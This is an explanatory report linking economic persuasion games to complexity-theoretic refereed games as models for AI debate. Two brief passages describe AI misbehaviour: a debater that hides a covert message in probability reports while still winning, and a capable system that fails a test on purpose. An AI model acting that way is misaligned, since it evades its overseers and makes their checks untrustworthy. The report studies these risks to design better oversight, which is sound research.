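# How Economic Persuasion Games Correspond to the Refereed Games of Complexity Theory

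## What are persuasion games and refereed games?

A persuasion game is an economic model in which a decision-maker depends on people with a stake in the outcome for information. A refereed game is a model from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In a refereed game, two players with great computing power argue for opposite answers to a question, and a referee with much less computing power picks the winner.

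AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, has features of both persuasion games and refereed games. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question until they reach a limit. A human then decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each system for winning. The paper's formal argument comes from complexity theory. But a debater also chooses which facts to show the human, as a salesman does with a customer, and economists model that behavior with persuasion games.

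Economists call the decision maker the receiver or listener, while complexity theorists call them the verifier or referee. This report uses "judge" for all of these and "advocate" for anyone who argues before the judge.

### The economists' model

The model starts with a state of the world, s, which is everything relevant to the decision that the judge cannot see, such as the condition of the battery in a used electric car. The judge knows only how likely each state was beforehand, which economists call the prior. One or more advocates (the "senders") know s. They send messages to the judge, who then takes an action that determines how well everyone does. An advocate usually wants the same action whatever s is. The car's seller, for example, wants a high price whether the battery is good or bad.

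Persuasion games differ mainly in M(s), the set of messages an advocate can send when the state is s. If a message is available only in certain states, receiving it proves that the true state is one of them. An advocate may be able to prove a claim when it is true but unable to prove its negation when the claim is false. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. A pianist can perform a sonata or bang on the keys at random, while everyone else can only bang. A sonata therefore proves that the person can play, but no performance can prove that someone can't, because a pianist could also bang on the keys.

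Hard evidence is a message that can be sent only in some states, so an advocate can withhold it but can't forge it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) uses a version in which a message is any set of states that contains the true one. A seller may say "fair or better" if the battery is excellent, but not if it is poor. Cheap talk is the case where M(s) is the same in every state, so a message proves nothing by itself. It can still inform the judge if advocates in different states want different things. But a seller who always wants more money will say "excellent" every time, and the buyer will learn nothing.

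The car is worth £10,000 with an excellent battery, £7,000 with a fair one and £4,000 with a poor one, all equally likely. A garage has tested the battery and given the seller a certificate of the result, which the seller can show or withhold. So M(excellent) contains two messages, the "excellent" certificate and silence, and likewise for the other states. The buyer pays what she expects the car to be worth.

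To predict what happens, economists look for an equilibrium. In the version that Titova and Zhang use, four things must hold:

- In every state, the advocate sends whichever available message works out best for him, given how the judge will respond.
- After every message, the judge takes the action that is best for her, given what she then believes.
- Her beliefs follow from the prior and the advocate's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, wherever that rule applies.
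- She puts no weight on any state that the evidence rules out.

Suppose that no seller shows a certificate. The buyer then pays the average value, £7,000. This is not an equilibrium, because the owner of an excellent battery can get £10,000 by showing the certificate. Once those owners do so, the buyer infers that a silent seller has a fair or poor battery and pays £5,500, so the owner of a fair battery prefers to show the certificate too. Only owners of poor batteries then stay silent, and the buyer pays them £4,000. The buyer therefore always learns the battery's state, even though disclosure is voluntary. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved a general form of it in 1981.

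This result can fail when some sellers have no certificate to show. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever the condition of their battery, never had it tested. Buyers will then pay £6,250 for a car offered without a certificate, because three-quarters of the silent sellers have none (their cars are worth £7,000 on average) and the other quarter are hiding a poor one. A seller with a poor result gains £2,250 by hiding it. Ben-Porath and colleagues trace this variant to the accounting scholar Ronald Dye in 1985 and describe it as the most widely used way of relaxing the assumption that advocates can prove everything.

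Unraveling can also fail when the judge has only two actions. If every seller has a certificate, as in the earlier case, but the price is fixed at £6,000, the buyer can only take the car or leave it. The car is worth £7,000 on average, so in one equilibrium she buys without seeing a certificate, and no seller has a reason to show one. In another equilibrium, she refuses any car that comes without a certificate. This ambiguity matters for debates because the verdict is normally a yes or a no.

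### The complexity theorists' model

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to any input of a certain kind, such as whether a partly filled Sudoku grid of any size has a solution. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n⁵. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as their working definition of "fast". This definition is generous, since it includes algorithms that take n⁵⁰ steps, but it excludes those that need 2ⁿ.

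Four classes of decision problem will come up repeatedly. Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, gives short definitions, which in plainer words are these:

- **P**: the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves.
- **NP**: the problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a string of polynomial length that lets a polynomial-time algorithm confirm the answer. For a "no", every purported witness fails the check.
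- **PSPACE**: the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example that Irving and colleagues give.
- **EXP**: the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in n.

Each class contains the ones above it.

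For Sudoku, the witness is a completed grid. Finding one may take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each row, column and box (27 groups in the ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle) contains every digit once and that the printed digits are unchanged. No single completed grid can establish a "no" answer, because "no" is a claim about every possible way of filling in the grid.

In an interactive proof, a prover converses with a verifier instead of simply handing over a witness. The prover is untrusted and has unlimited computing power, and it tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that the answer is yes. The verifier may ask questions and toss coins. The proof must be complete, meaning that if the answer is yes, some prover convinces the verifier with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that if the answer is no, every prover fails except with small probability.

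A refereed game adds an opponent. One prover argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and a polynomial-time referee decides between them. The survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) requires the correct side to be able to win with probability at least two-thirds. When the answer is yes, some yes-prover must win with at least that probability whatever the no-prover does, and when the answer is no, some no-prover must do the same against any yes-prover. The two-thirds figure is arbitrary, because the referee can make errors as rare as one likes by running the game many times and taking the majority verdict. Soundness is easier to achieve than with a single prover, because the referee doesn't have to detect every false proof unaided as long as a competent opponent could expose it.

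Sudoku shows how an opposing prover helps the referee. Suppose the referee must decide whether a puzzle has *exactly one* solution. A single prover can present a solution, but that doesn't show there are no others. With two provers, the yes-prover presents a solution and the no-prover replies with a different one if it can. The referee checks both grids. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the no-prover can't produce a second. If it has several, the no-prover presents another, and if it has none, the yes-prover fails at the start. The referee can therefore answer a question about all possible grids by quickly checking at most two.

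Longer arguments work the same way. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) starts from a version in which the provers take turns writing on a tape that everyone can read, for polynomially many rounds. The referee then reads the whole transcript and rules. Games of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

All of this presumes that an algorithm can do the final check, but no algorithm defines whether a clause in a contract is fair. Complexity theorists handle such gaps with an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the oracle represents human judgment and other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. The debaters and the verifier can all query it. A debater's query represents an AI system predicting what a person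 would say, while a verifier's query represents asking the person. Asking takes time and money, so the goal is to keep the number of verifier queries small. The model also allows an oracle whose answers vary from one query to the next, as people's do.

### Two kinds of ignorant judge

In both persuasion games and refereed games, a judge must decide a question that it can't settle alone. The advocates know more or can compute more than the judge, and they want a particular verdict whether or not it is right. They can mislead the judge only so far, because the judge can rely on some of what they send, whether a certificate that nobody could have forged or a calculation short enough to redo.

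| | Persuasion game | Refereed game |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge starts with | The prior over states | The whole input |
| What the judge lacks | Knowledge of the state s | The time to work out the answer |
| The advocates' advantage | They know s | Unlimited computing power |
| What an advocate may send | Only messages in M(s) | Any string of polynomial length |
| What counts as a solution | An equilibrium | Completeness and soundness on every input |

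The deepest difference between the two games is why the judge doesn't know the answer. The car buyer reasons perfectly and follows the implications of silence to the last step, but someone else has the certificate, so thinking faster wouldn't help her. The referee has the whole Sudoku grid from the start, which is enough to determine the answer, but needs more time to work it out.

Irving and colleagues noticed this distinction. They allow for questions too large to show a human in full, such as one about a ten-gigapixel image, by letting the debaters reveal small pieces. They add that this works only if the revealed pieces cannot be lies, and that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Their paper therefore effectively assumes hard evidence, even though its theorem is about computing power. It needs this assumption because a human judge can lack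 both information and computing power. For example, a person judging a debate over a thousand-page contract hasn't read all of it and couldn't follow every implication if she had.

### Why the comparison is being made now

Much of the recent interest traces to funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 AISI launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first awards, to 60 projects, and said £27 million was available (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

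The programme's economics agenda, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists cheap talk and the disclosure of verifiable information among the tools AISI hopes researchers will apply to AI. The first question under that heading is how the best disclosure strategy for an AI with its own aims interacts with debate protocols, and under what assumptions those protocols fail. Under a separate heading, bounded rationality, AISI notes that much alignment work uses complexity theory to model limited reasoners, and asks whether other models would give different equilibria in the debate game. The agenda therefore treats missing information and limited computing power separately, though debate appears under both headings.

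The programme has funded work in both traditions. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to set rewards and permissions for an AI whose abilities and aims are unknown. They treat ability as a kind of hard evidence, because a capable system can fail a test on purpose but a weak one can't pass it. On the complexity side, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI through interactive proofs, acknowledges support from the same project.

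Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, come closer to joining the two subjects. They treat a debate both as a way to verify an answer and as a channel for a debater's strategic communication. They study a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which one debater reports, step by step, the probability that the next bit of a computation is a 1. The other debater may challenge any report, and the verifier then samples the oracle and rejects the report if it is off by more than a set tolerance. The first debater can shift its numbers slightly within that tolerance, still win the debate, and use the pattern of shifts to tell the verifier about an unrelated matter. The leak in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A correct verdict therefore doesn't determine what else the verifier learns from the debate. However,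 the hidden fact is by construction irrelevant to the question under debate, so the result has little bearing on the central worry in persuasion games, that an advocate will obtain the wrong decision by withholding information.

A search of both literatures up to December 2026 found no theorem that equates the two frameworks. Some links between them rest on proofs, while others are only resemblances that a researcher has mentioned in passing. The rest have to be built by translating a model from one field into the terms of the other, and a theorem carries over only if its assumptions still hold in the translated model.

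## What can a fast referee decide by hearing two opposed provers?

Complexity theorists know exactly which problems the referee can decide in most versions of the refereed game. The answer depends on how long the provers may argue and how much each prover sees of the other's exchange with the referee.

### Arguing in public

Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that games played on a public tape decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. In their model, as Feigenbaum describes it, the referee tosses no coins, so the correct side can always win, not just with high probability.

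The word "exactly" covers two claims, one of which is that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to find the winner of any such game. Suppose a game lasts 10 rounds and each message is 100 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, far too many to store, but an algorithm can go through them one at a time, holding only the current transcript and a short note on each round. It runs the referee's calculation at the end of each transcript, then works backwards to find who wins from each earlier position. "Yes" wins from a position where the yes-prover moves next if at least one message leads to a win, and from a position where the no-prover moves next only if every message does. After working out one branch, the algorithm erases it and reuses the memory. The search takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows because it limits only memory.

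The other claim is that every problem in PSPACE has such a game. A computer that solves a problem with S bits of memory has about 2^S possible memory states. If it returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so it must finish within about 2^S steps. The yes-prover claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes down the contents of the memory at the halfway point. The no-prover picks the half it disputes, and the yes-prover gives the contents midway through that half. After about S rounds of this, they disagree about a single step, which the referee can check.

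If the original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the yes-prover names, so a competent no-prover can always choose a false half to challenge. The yes-prover can defend a true claim by reporting the actual memory contents at each midpoint. About 1,000 rounds are enough to check a computation that uses 1,000 bits of memory and runs for up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

The standard example of a PSPACE problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Here is one with three variables, each of which is either true or false:

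∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

In words, there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all three clauses true. In the game, the yes-prover chooses the variables marked ∃ ("there is") and the no-prover chooses those marked ∀ ("for every"), in the order in which they appear:

1. The yes-prover sets x to true, which satisfies the clause "x or y" whatever happens next. If it had set x to false, the no-prover could have set y to false and won at once.
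2. The no-prover sets y to false. Now "y or z" depends on z.
3. The yes-prover sets z to true.

The referee substitutes the three values, finds that every clause holds and rules for "yes". If the no-prover had set y to true, the yes-prover would have won by setting z to false. The formula is therefore true, and the yes-prover's winning strategy is to set x to true and z to the opposite of y.

The order of the variables matters. If the yes-prover had to choose z before the no-prover chose y, the no-prover could set y equal to z, and one of the last two clauses would fail.

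With 200 alternating variables, a complete strategy may need a reply to each of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of opposing moves, which is too many to write out as a witness for the referee. In the game, the provers play only one sequence of 200 moves, and the opponent has an incentive to choose the moves most likely to expose a flaw. The example is general because a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind.

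Feigenbaum calls the match between PSPACE and public games extremely robust. It still holds, for instance, if coin tosses replace the no-prover or if the referee reads only a few bits of the transcript. According to *The Complexity of Deciding Characteristic Formulae Modulo Nested Simulation (extended abstract)* (2025), polynomial memory is still enough to find the winner even when each round involves solving a polynomial number of PSPACE problems. So a public debate lets a fast referee match one with the power of PSPACE, which would learn nothing from the debate that it couldn't work out alone.

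The fast referee's gain depends on P being smaller than PSPACE. If they were equal, the referee could answer every question in PSPACE without provers, and P would also equal NP. Most computer scientists think P and NP differ. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story from late November, still describes this as unproved, days after OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about a related algebraic question.

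### Questioning the provers in private

A referee might instead question each prover out of the other's hearing. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with competing provers to work that Uriel Feige and colleagues began in 1988. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) describes a version in which the messages between the referee and one prover stay hidden from the other.

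When the provers' messages are hidden from each other, a prover may need to choose its moves at random. In a public game neither prover needs randomness, because whoever moves next can see everything that has happened and play the best move. Now suppose each prover privately gives the referee a number from 1 to 3, and the no-prover wins if the numbers match. A yes-prover that always says 2 loses to a no-prover that always says 2, and any other fixed choice has the same weakness. A yes-prover that picks each number with equal probability wins two times in three against every opponent. Game theorists call a fixed plan a pure strategy and a random choice among plans a mixed strategy. In this game, only a mixed strategy can guarantee the two-thirds chance of winning that the definition of a refereed game requires.

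Mixed strategies make it much harder to work out who should win. A plan for a long conversation must include an answer to every question the referee might ask at every stage. If the questions total 100 bits, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of them and, even with one-bit answers, 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰ plans. An algorithm that compared all the plans would take doubly exponential time.

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a way around this in 1992. Their algorithm works on the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves, without listing whole plans. If both players remember everything they have done and heard, it finds the best mixed strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. A refereed game has polynomially many moves, each of polynomial length, so its tree has exponential size. Exponential time is therefore enough to find the winner, so every problem that refereed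 games decide is in EXP.

Feige and Joe Kilian proved the converse in 1997, that every problem in EXP has a refereed game. Gutoski and Watrous trace the method of that proof to arithmetization, a technique that Carsten Lund and colleagues developed for single-prover proofs. Arithmetization recasts statements about a computation as statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree have different values at almost every point. If the degree is 1,000 and the referee chooses among a billion points at random, the probability that the values match at the chosen point is at most one in a million. A single random test can therefore expose an error in a record too long for the referee to read. But the prover must not know the point in advance, or it could prepare a false polynomial that has the right value there.

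The extra power comes from concealment rather than from coin tosses. The *RG* entry in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, notes that the games decide only PSPACE if the referee's coin tosses are public. Private questioning also makes it more certain that the provers help. Theorists have known since the 1960s that EXP contains problems outside P, so the provers certainly help, at least compared with a lone referee that tosses no coins.

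In refereed delegation, a client with little computing power gives the same job to two or more servers and relies on at least one being honest. *Refereed Learning* reports that one such protocol is now used commercially to give competing servers an incentive to be truthful.

### Short hearings

In the shortest game, each prover sends one message without seeing the other's, and then the referee rules. Ghosh and Watrous (2020) state in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* that the class of problems these games decide is S₂P. A problem is in S₂P if, whenever the answer is yes, some message from the yes-prover wins against every message from the no-prover, and whenever the answer is no, some message from the no-prover wins against every message from the yes-prover.

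Deciding whether a Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution is a problem of this kind. The yes-prover sends a completed grid, and the no-prover sends two different ones if it can. The referee rules "no" if the no-prover's two grids are both valid. Otherwise, it rules "yes" if the yes-prover's grid is valid and "no" if it isn't. The prover defending the correct answer can therefore always win, whatever the other prover sends.

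This definition of S₂P leaves out mixed strategies, but allowing them doesn't enlarge the class. In 1994, Ingo Althöfer, and separately Richard Lipton and Neal Young, showed that a prover who chooses at random from a short list of messages can do almost as well as one who chooses from all of them. If a prover has a two-thirds chance of winning using all 1,000-bit messages, a list of about 12,500 is enough to keep a better-than-even chance against every opposing message. The prover can send the whole list as one long message. The referee plays every message on one prover's list against every message on the other's and rules for whichever side wins more often.

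In the number-guessing game, for example, the yes-prover would send the list 1, 2, 3. It could send the list openly, because any number the opponent names matches only one of the three. This is why secrecy doesn't matter in games where each prover sends one message. According to *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (2008), the standard definition of S₂P even lets one prover see the other's message.

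S₂P is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Jin-Yi Cai showed that S₂P lies within ZPP^NP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can solve without error in expected polynomial time.

The picture changes if the referee first sends each prover a private question. A strategy is then a rule with an answer to every possible question, which is too long to send as a list. Feige and Kilian proved that games with one question and one answer per prover decide exactly PSPACE. One private exchange with each prover therefore achieves as much as a public argument of any polynomial length. (The literature numbers these games inconsistently. Feige and Kilian's RG(1) is the game with one question and one answer, which Ghosh and Watrous call RG(2).)

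Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, proved a more general version of the PSPACE upper bound, with a small team of provers on each side. For the ordinary game with one prover per side, the method comes down to this:

- Start with a yes-prover that gives every possible answer to each question with equal probability.
- Find the no-prover's best response.
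- Reduce the weight of each of the yes-prover's answers according to how badly it does against that response, and rescale the weights so that they are probabilities again.
- Repeat, and average the strategies from all the repetitions.

The average comes close to the best possible strategy after about (ln D)/ε² repetitions, where D is the number of possible answers and ε is a tenth of the permitted error. For 1,000-bit answers and a permitted error of 0.1, that is about 7 million repetitions. The number of repetitions grows in proportion to the length of the answers rather than to their number, so it stays polynomial. Many processors could share the work of each repetition, and a known theorem converts a parallel algorithm of this kind into one that uses polynomial memory.

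Gutoski could not extend the method to games in which the referee exchanges three or more messages with each prover, because the argument needs a tight bound on how much an answer can lose in one repetition. The power of games with any fixed number of messages above two had been open since 1997, and could be PSPACE, EXP or something in between.

The problem still appears to be open. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, 2026, and none of their titles concerns this problem. One group contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about games in which the two provers cooperate.

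### What the provers know and remember

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, made the closest early link between refereed games and game theory. They asked how the provers' knowledge and memory affect which problems a referee can decide. They defined a polynomially definable game system, in which both provers and the referee see the input x. The provers send their moves to the referee, which decides how much to tell each of them about the state of play. Each input defines a zero-sum game between the provers with polynomially many moves.

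They then used two standard terms from game theory. A player has perfect information if it knows every earlier move, and perfect recall if it remembers everything it has done and heard. A prover that the referee questions in private can have perfect recall without perfect information.

Public argument is the special case in which the referee passes everything on, so both provers have perfect information and the class is PSPACE. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that the class is EXP if both provers have only perfect recall. Their proof only required the referee to distinguish a winning chance of at least one-half from any lower chance. Feige and Kilian later showed that the result still holds if the chance must be either at least two-thirds or at most one-third.

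A forgetful prover can be more useful to the referee than one with perfect recall. If only the yes-prover has imperfect recall, the class grows to NEXP, the problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses of exponential length that an exponential-time algorithm can check. In the extreme case, the yes-prover remembers nothing, so its answer to a question can't depend on earlier questions. It then behaves like a fixed document of exponential length in which the referee can look up any entry. A prover with perfect recall is harder to check because, as *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) notes, it can adapt its cheating from round to round. If only the no-prover forgets, the class is coNEXP, the problems whose "no" answers have such witnesses.

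A powerful prover that forgets can also be seen as a team whose members can't confer, and Gutoski treats the two as the same model. Detectives use the same principle when they interview suspects in separate rooms.

A refereed game is a zero-sum game in the economists' sense, and the proof of the EXP upper bound uses an algorithm for solving such games that Koller and Megiddo published in *Games and Economic Behavior*. But a refereed game is not a persuasion game, because nobody has private facts about x. The only thing hidden from a prover is the other prover's conversation with the referee. The referee also follows a fixed rule, whereas the judge in a persuasion game is a player with her own preferences.

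### Public and private testimony

An economist who designs a hearing must also choose whether to let the advocates hear each other. Suppose a car's seller made four long motorway trips and wants to admit to only one. A rival dealer holds a toll receipt for one of the four, and the seller doesn't know which. If the dealer speaks first in an open hearing, the seller admits to only that trip, and the story fits the evidence. If the buyer questions them separately, the seller has to guess which trip to admit to, and the receipt contradicts the story three times in four. A seller who really made only one trip can admit to it under either procedure, and the receipt will match.

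The buyer gains as the referee did in the number-guessing game, because a liar can't fit an answer to something it hasn't seen. Privacy matters less if the evidence allows only one story. For example, when every seller has a certificate of the battery's condition, a seller's silence is equally suspicious whether or not the seller has heard the dealer.

A referee that hears the provers privately can decide anything it could decide by hearing them publicly, since it can relay each prover's messages to the other. A buyer who can choose what to pass on can do the same, provided she can stick to the procedure she announces.

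The parallel is only an analogy, though. Private questions help the buyer learn facts about the car, whereas they let the referee check calculations that are probably beyond the reach of any public argument. In AI debate as Irving and colleagues first described it, each system sees what the other has said, so the debate is public and the relevant limit is PSPACE.

| What the provers see and remember | Length of the game | Problems the referee can decide |
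|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the referee or each other | One message each | S₂P |
| Their own question only | One question and one answer each | PSPACE |
| Their own exchange with the referee | A fixed number of messages, three or more | At least PSPACE, at most EXP; exact class unknown |
| Everything | Polynomially many rounds | PSPACE |
| Their own exchange with the referee | Polynomially many rounds | EXP |
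| As above, but the yes-prover forgets | Polynomially many rounds | NEXP |
| As above, but the no-prover forgets | Polynomially many rounds | coNEXP |
| As above, but both forget | Polynomially many rounds | At least EXP^NP, at most the second level of the exponential hierarchy |

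## Is evidence that cannot be forged the same as a proof that can be checked?

The car buyer trusts a certificate because no seller can produce a false one, while the referee trusts a completed Sudoku grid because it has checked the rows, columns and boxes itself. Both messages work only if the claim behind them is true, so a certificate resembles a witness such as the completed grid. For problems in NP, the definitions almost let us translate one into the other. The translation below is constructed from those definitions and is not a published theorem.

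### Turning witnesses into evidence

An economist who sets up a disclosure game lists the messages available in each state. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) represents this list as a graph, with a line from each state to every signal that the advocate can send in that state. Its examples of evidence include a job candidate's grades and degrees. A line may be missing because, for instance, a university would expose a false degree, but the model doesn't include the reason.

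In an NP proof, the advocate can send any string y, whatever the truth is, and the judge runs a fast algorithm V on y and the input x. If V(x, y) is true, y is a witness. Goldwasser's *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* gives the example of satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A witness here is such an assignment.

Here are three formulas with two variables, a and b:

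- **F1**: (a or b) and (not a or b)
- **F2**: (a or b) and (not a or not b)
- **F3**: (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b)

An advocate who wants the judge to rule "satisfiable" can send any of four strings, each giving a value for a and then a value for b. The judge substitutes the values, with these results:

| | true, true | true, false | false, true | false, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
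| F2 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| F3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Suppose the judge treats any string that fails the check as silence. The advocate for F1 then has three messages that differ in effect: "true, true", "false, true" and silence. The advocate for F3 has only silence. In general, M(x) consists of silence and every y for which V(x, y) is true. This is a disclosure game in which the state is the formula and the accepting witnesses are the hard evidence for "yes".

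A passing string has the same form as a message in Titova and Zhang's model, which is a set of states that includes the true one. "False, true" passes for F1 and F2 but not F3, so it amounts to the statement "the formula is F1 or F2", much as a car seller might say "fair or better". Soundness means that no such set contains an unsatisfiable formula, and completeness means that every satisfiable formula has at least one passing string.

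When the car's price was fixed, there were two equilibria. In one, the buyer refused any car without a certificate, and in the other, the buyer bought without checking for one. Only the first has a counterpart in NP, because the definition of NP requires the judge to reject unless given a string that passes the check.

### Why "no" may have no document

F3 is unsatisfiable, and an advocate for "no" could prove it by showing the judge that all four strings fail. But the number of strings doubles with each extra variable, so for a formula with 100 variables the advocate would have to show that about 10³⁰ strings fail.

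F3 also has a shorter refutation. The clause "not b" makes b false, so a must be true to satisfy the first clause and false to satisfy the second. A judge who can follow deductions could accept this in place of the full list. Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation short enough for a fast judge to check. Complexity theorists call the class of problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses coNP, and most expect it to differ from NP. A proof that it does would also show that P and NP differ.

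The length of a refutation depends on what the judge can check. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of a formula that is satisfiable only if 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with no two sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time to establish it, because they work through the possible arrangements without counting the pigeons. A judge who accepts only the elimination of cases would therefore need an astronomically long document to verify what a counting argument shows in one line.

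In the disclosure game, M(s) depends on the state but not on who is listening. In the translated game, it also depends on the judge's checking procedure, so the advocates have more evidence they can show to a better-educated judge.

### Documents on both sides

Some problems are in both NP and coNP. One example is deciding whether a number N has a prime factor smaller than k. If it does, the advocate for "yes" can show the factor, and the judge can divide N by it. If it doesn't, the advocate for "no" can show all of N's prime factors. The judge multiplies them to confirm that they give N and tests that each is prime, which a polynomial-time algorithm can do.

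Take N = 1,591, which is 37 × 43. If k is 40, the "yes" side shows 37. If k is 30, the "no" side shows 37 and 43. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the judge could still easily check these answers, even if she could not find the factors herself.

A dispute like this resembles one between a tenant and a landlord over last month's rent, in which the tenant would have a receipt if he had paid and the landlord would have a returned cheque if he hadn't. Whichever party is telling the truth holds a document. (Economists study a looser condition, refutability, in which some party always has evidence against a false claim.)

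When only "yes" has witnesses, as in satisfiability, the judge has to base a "no" verdict on the advocate's failure to produce one, so she has to assume that a competent advocate would have found a witness if one existed. When both answers have witnesses, as they do here, she can base either verdict on a witness and doesn't need that assumption.

### A judge who has nothing to learn

The translation fails if the judge reasons as well as economists usually assume. In their standard model, a fact is a set of states, and the judge knows it if it holds in every state she considers possible. Suppose she can read the formula, as the referee can, and it is F3. F3 is unsatisfiable in every state she considers possible, so she already knows the answer and the advocates have nothing to tell her. The same would be true of a formula with two million variables.

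Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that people in the standard model know every tautology and every logical consequence of what they know. Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 is 1,591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1,600 − 9. Far fewer could find the prime factors of 1,591. But the two answers have the same content, so the standard model does not allow someone to know one and not the other.

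The judge in an NP proof is such a person. A witness helps her because she can check whether it is valid, even though she can't decide the original question on her own.

An economist could restore the judge's ignorance by adding a prior over formulas, but this replaces her lack of time with a lack of information, which the translation was supposed to avoid. If the advocate knows which formula nature has drawn and the judge doesn't, the judge is unsure whether it is satisfiable and learns something from a string that passes V. But she can't run V without the formula, so somebody has to run it for her and report the result, which makes the evidence reliable by assumption again.

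She might instead look at the formula but reason only from its surface. If 30% of the formulas of that size she has come across were satisfiable, she could start at 30%. This is probably closer to what people do, but it has problems of its own:

- She may find the answer by thinking for another hour. Her belief then changes although she has received no message, and the standard model has no place for that.
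- The same question belongs to many classes. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite (not prime). People find this hard for large numbers in general and trivial for large numbers that end in 0. So the judge's starting point depends on what she happens to notice.
- A prior only supports guarantees about averages. If 99% of formulas are satisfiable, a judge who accepts them all is right 99% of the time and wrong about every unsatisfiable one. Soundness has to hold for each input.

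Logicians have tried to model limited reasoners directly. Among the approaches that Halpern and Pucella compare, "algorithmic knowledge" is closest to the referee, because it defines what a person knows as what some algorithm available to them can work out. Another approach, "impossible possible worlds", would suit an economist better. It lets a person treat a logically false statement as possible, so the judge could give positive probability both to "F3 is satisfiable" and to its negation. But the modeler must decide which logically false statements the judge treats as possible.

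Aaronson suggests describing knowledge as an ability to answer an infinite family of questions quickly. A person may know a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring without contradiction, even if they know everything that can be built from their methods. In 1965, Alan Cobham listed a few basic functions and rules for combining them that generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, and a judge who can compute all of these still isn't omniscient.

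That standard works well as questions grow without limit, but less well for a single question. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, so by this standard anyone who knows the rules already knows how to play perfectly. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. Until someone solves it, a disclosure game played with witnesses will misrepresent the judge, even though it lists the right messages.

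### Evidence that is only hard to forge

An NP verifier never accepts a false claim, but many proof systems give a weaker guarantee. In the probabilistic proofs that Goldwasser describes, the verifier tosses coins, always accepts a correct proof, and accepts a false claim with probability below one-half. Running the check 20 times and requiring a pass each time reduces that probability to below one in a million.

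Passing repeated tests is as good as certainty for most purposes, but it isn't hard evidence. A certificate that exists only in certain states rules out all the others, however likely they were before, whereas a passed test only shifts the odds. Suppose the judge initially gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and a false claim would pass with the same probability. After a pass, she should consider the claim about equally likely to be true or false. Forty runs would raise her confidence in the claim above 99.9999%. She can make the evidence as strong as she likes by adding runs, but the number she needs depends on her prior, which doesn't matter when the evidence is hard.

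Other systems, which cryptographers call arguments, are sound only against advocates with limited computing power. Convincing proofs of false claims exist, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. These systems depend on assumptions about what is hard to compute. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes one family of these assumptions as games that an efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning.

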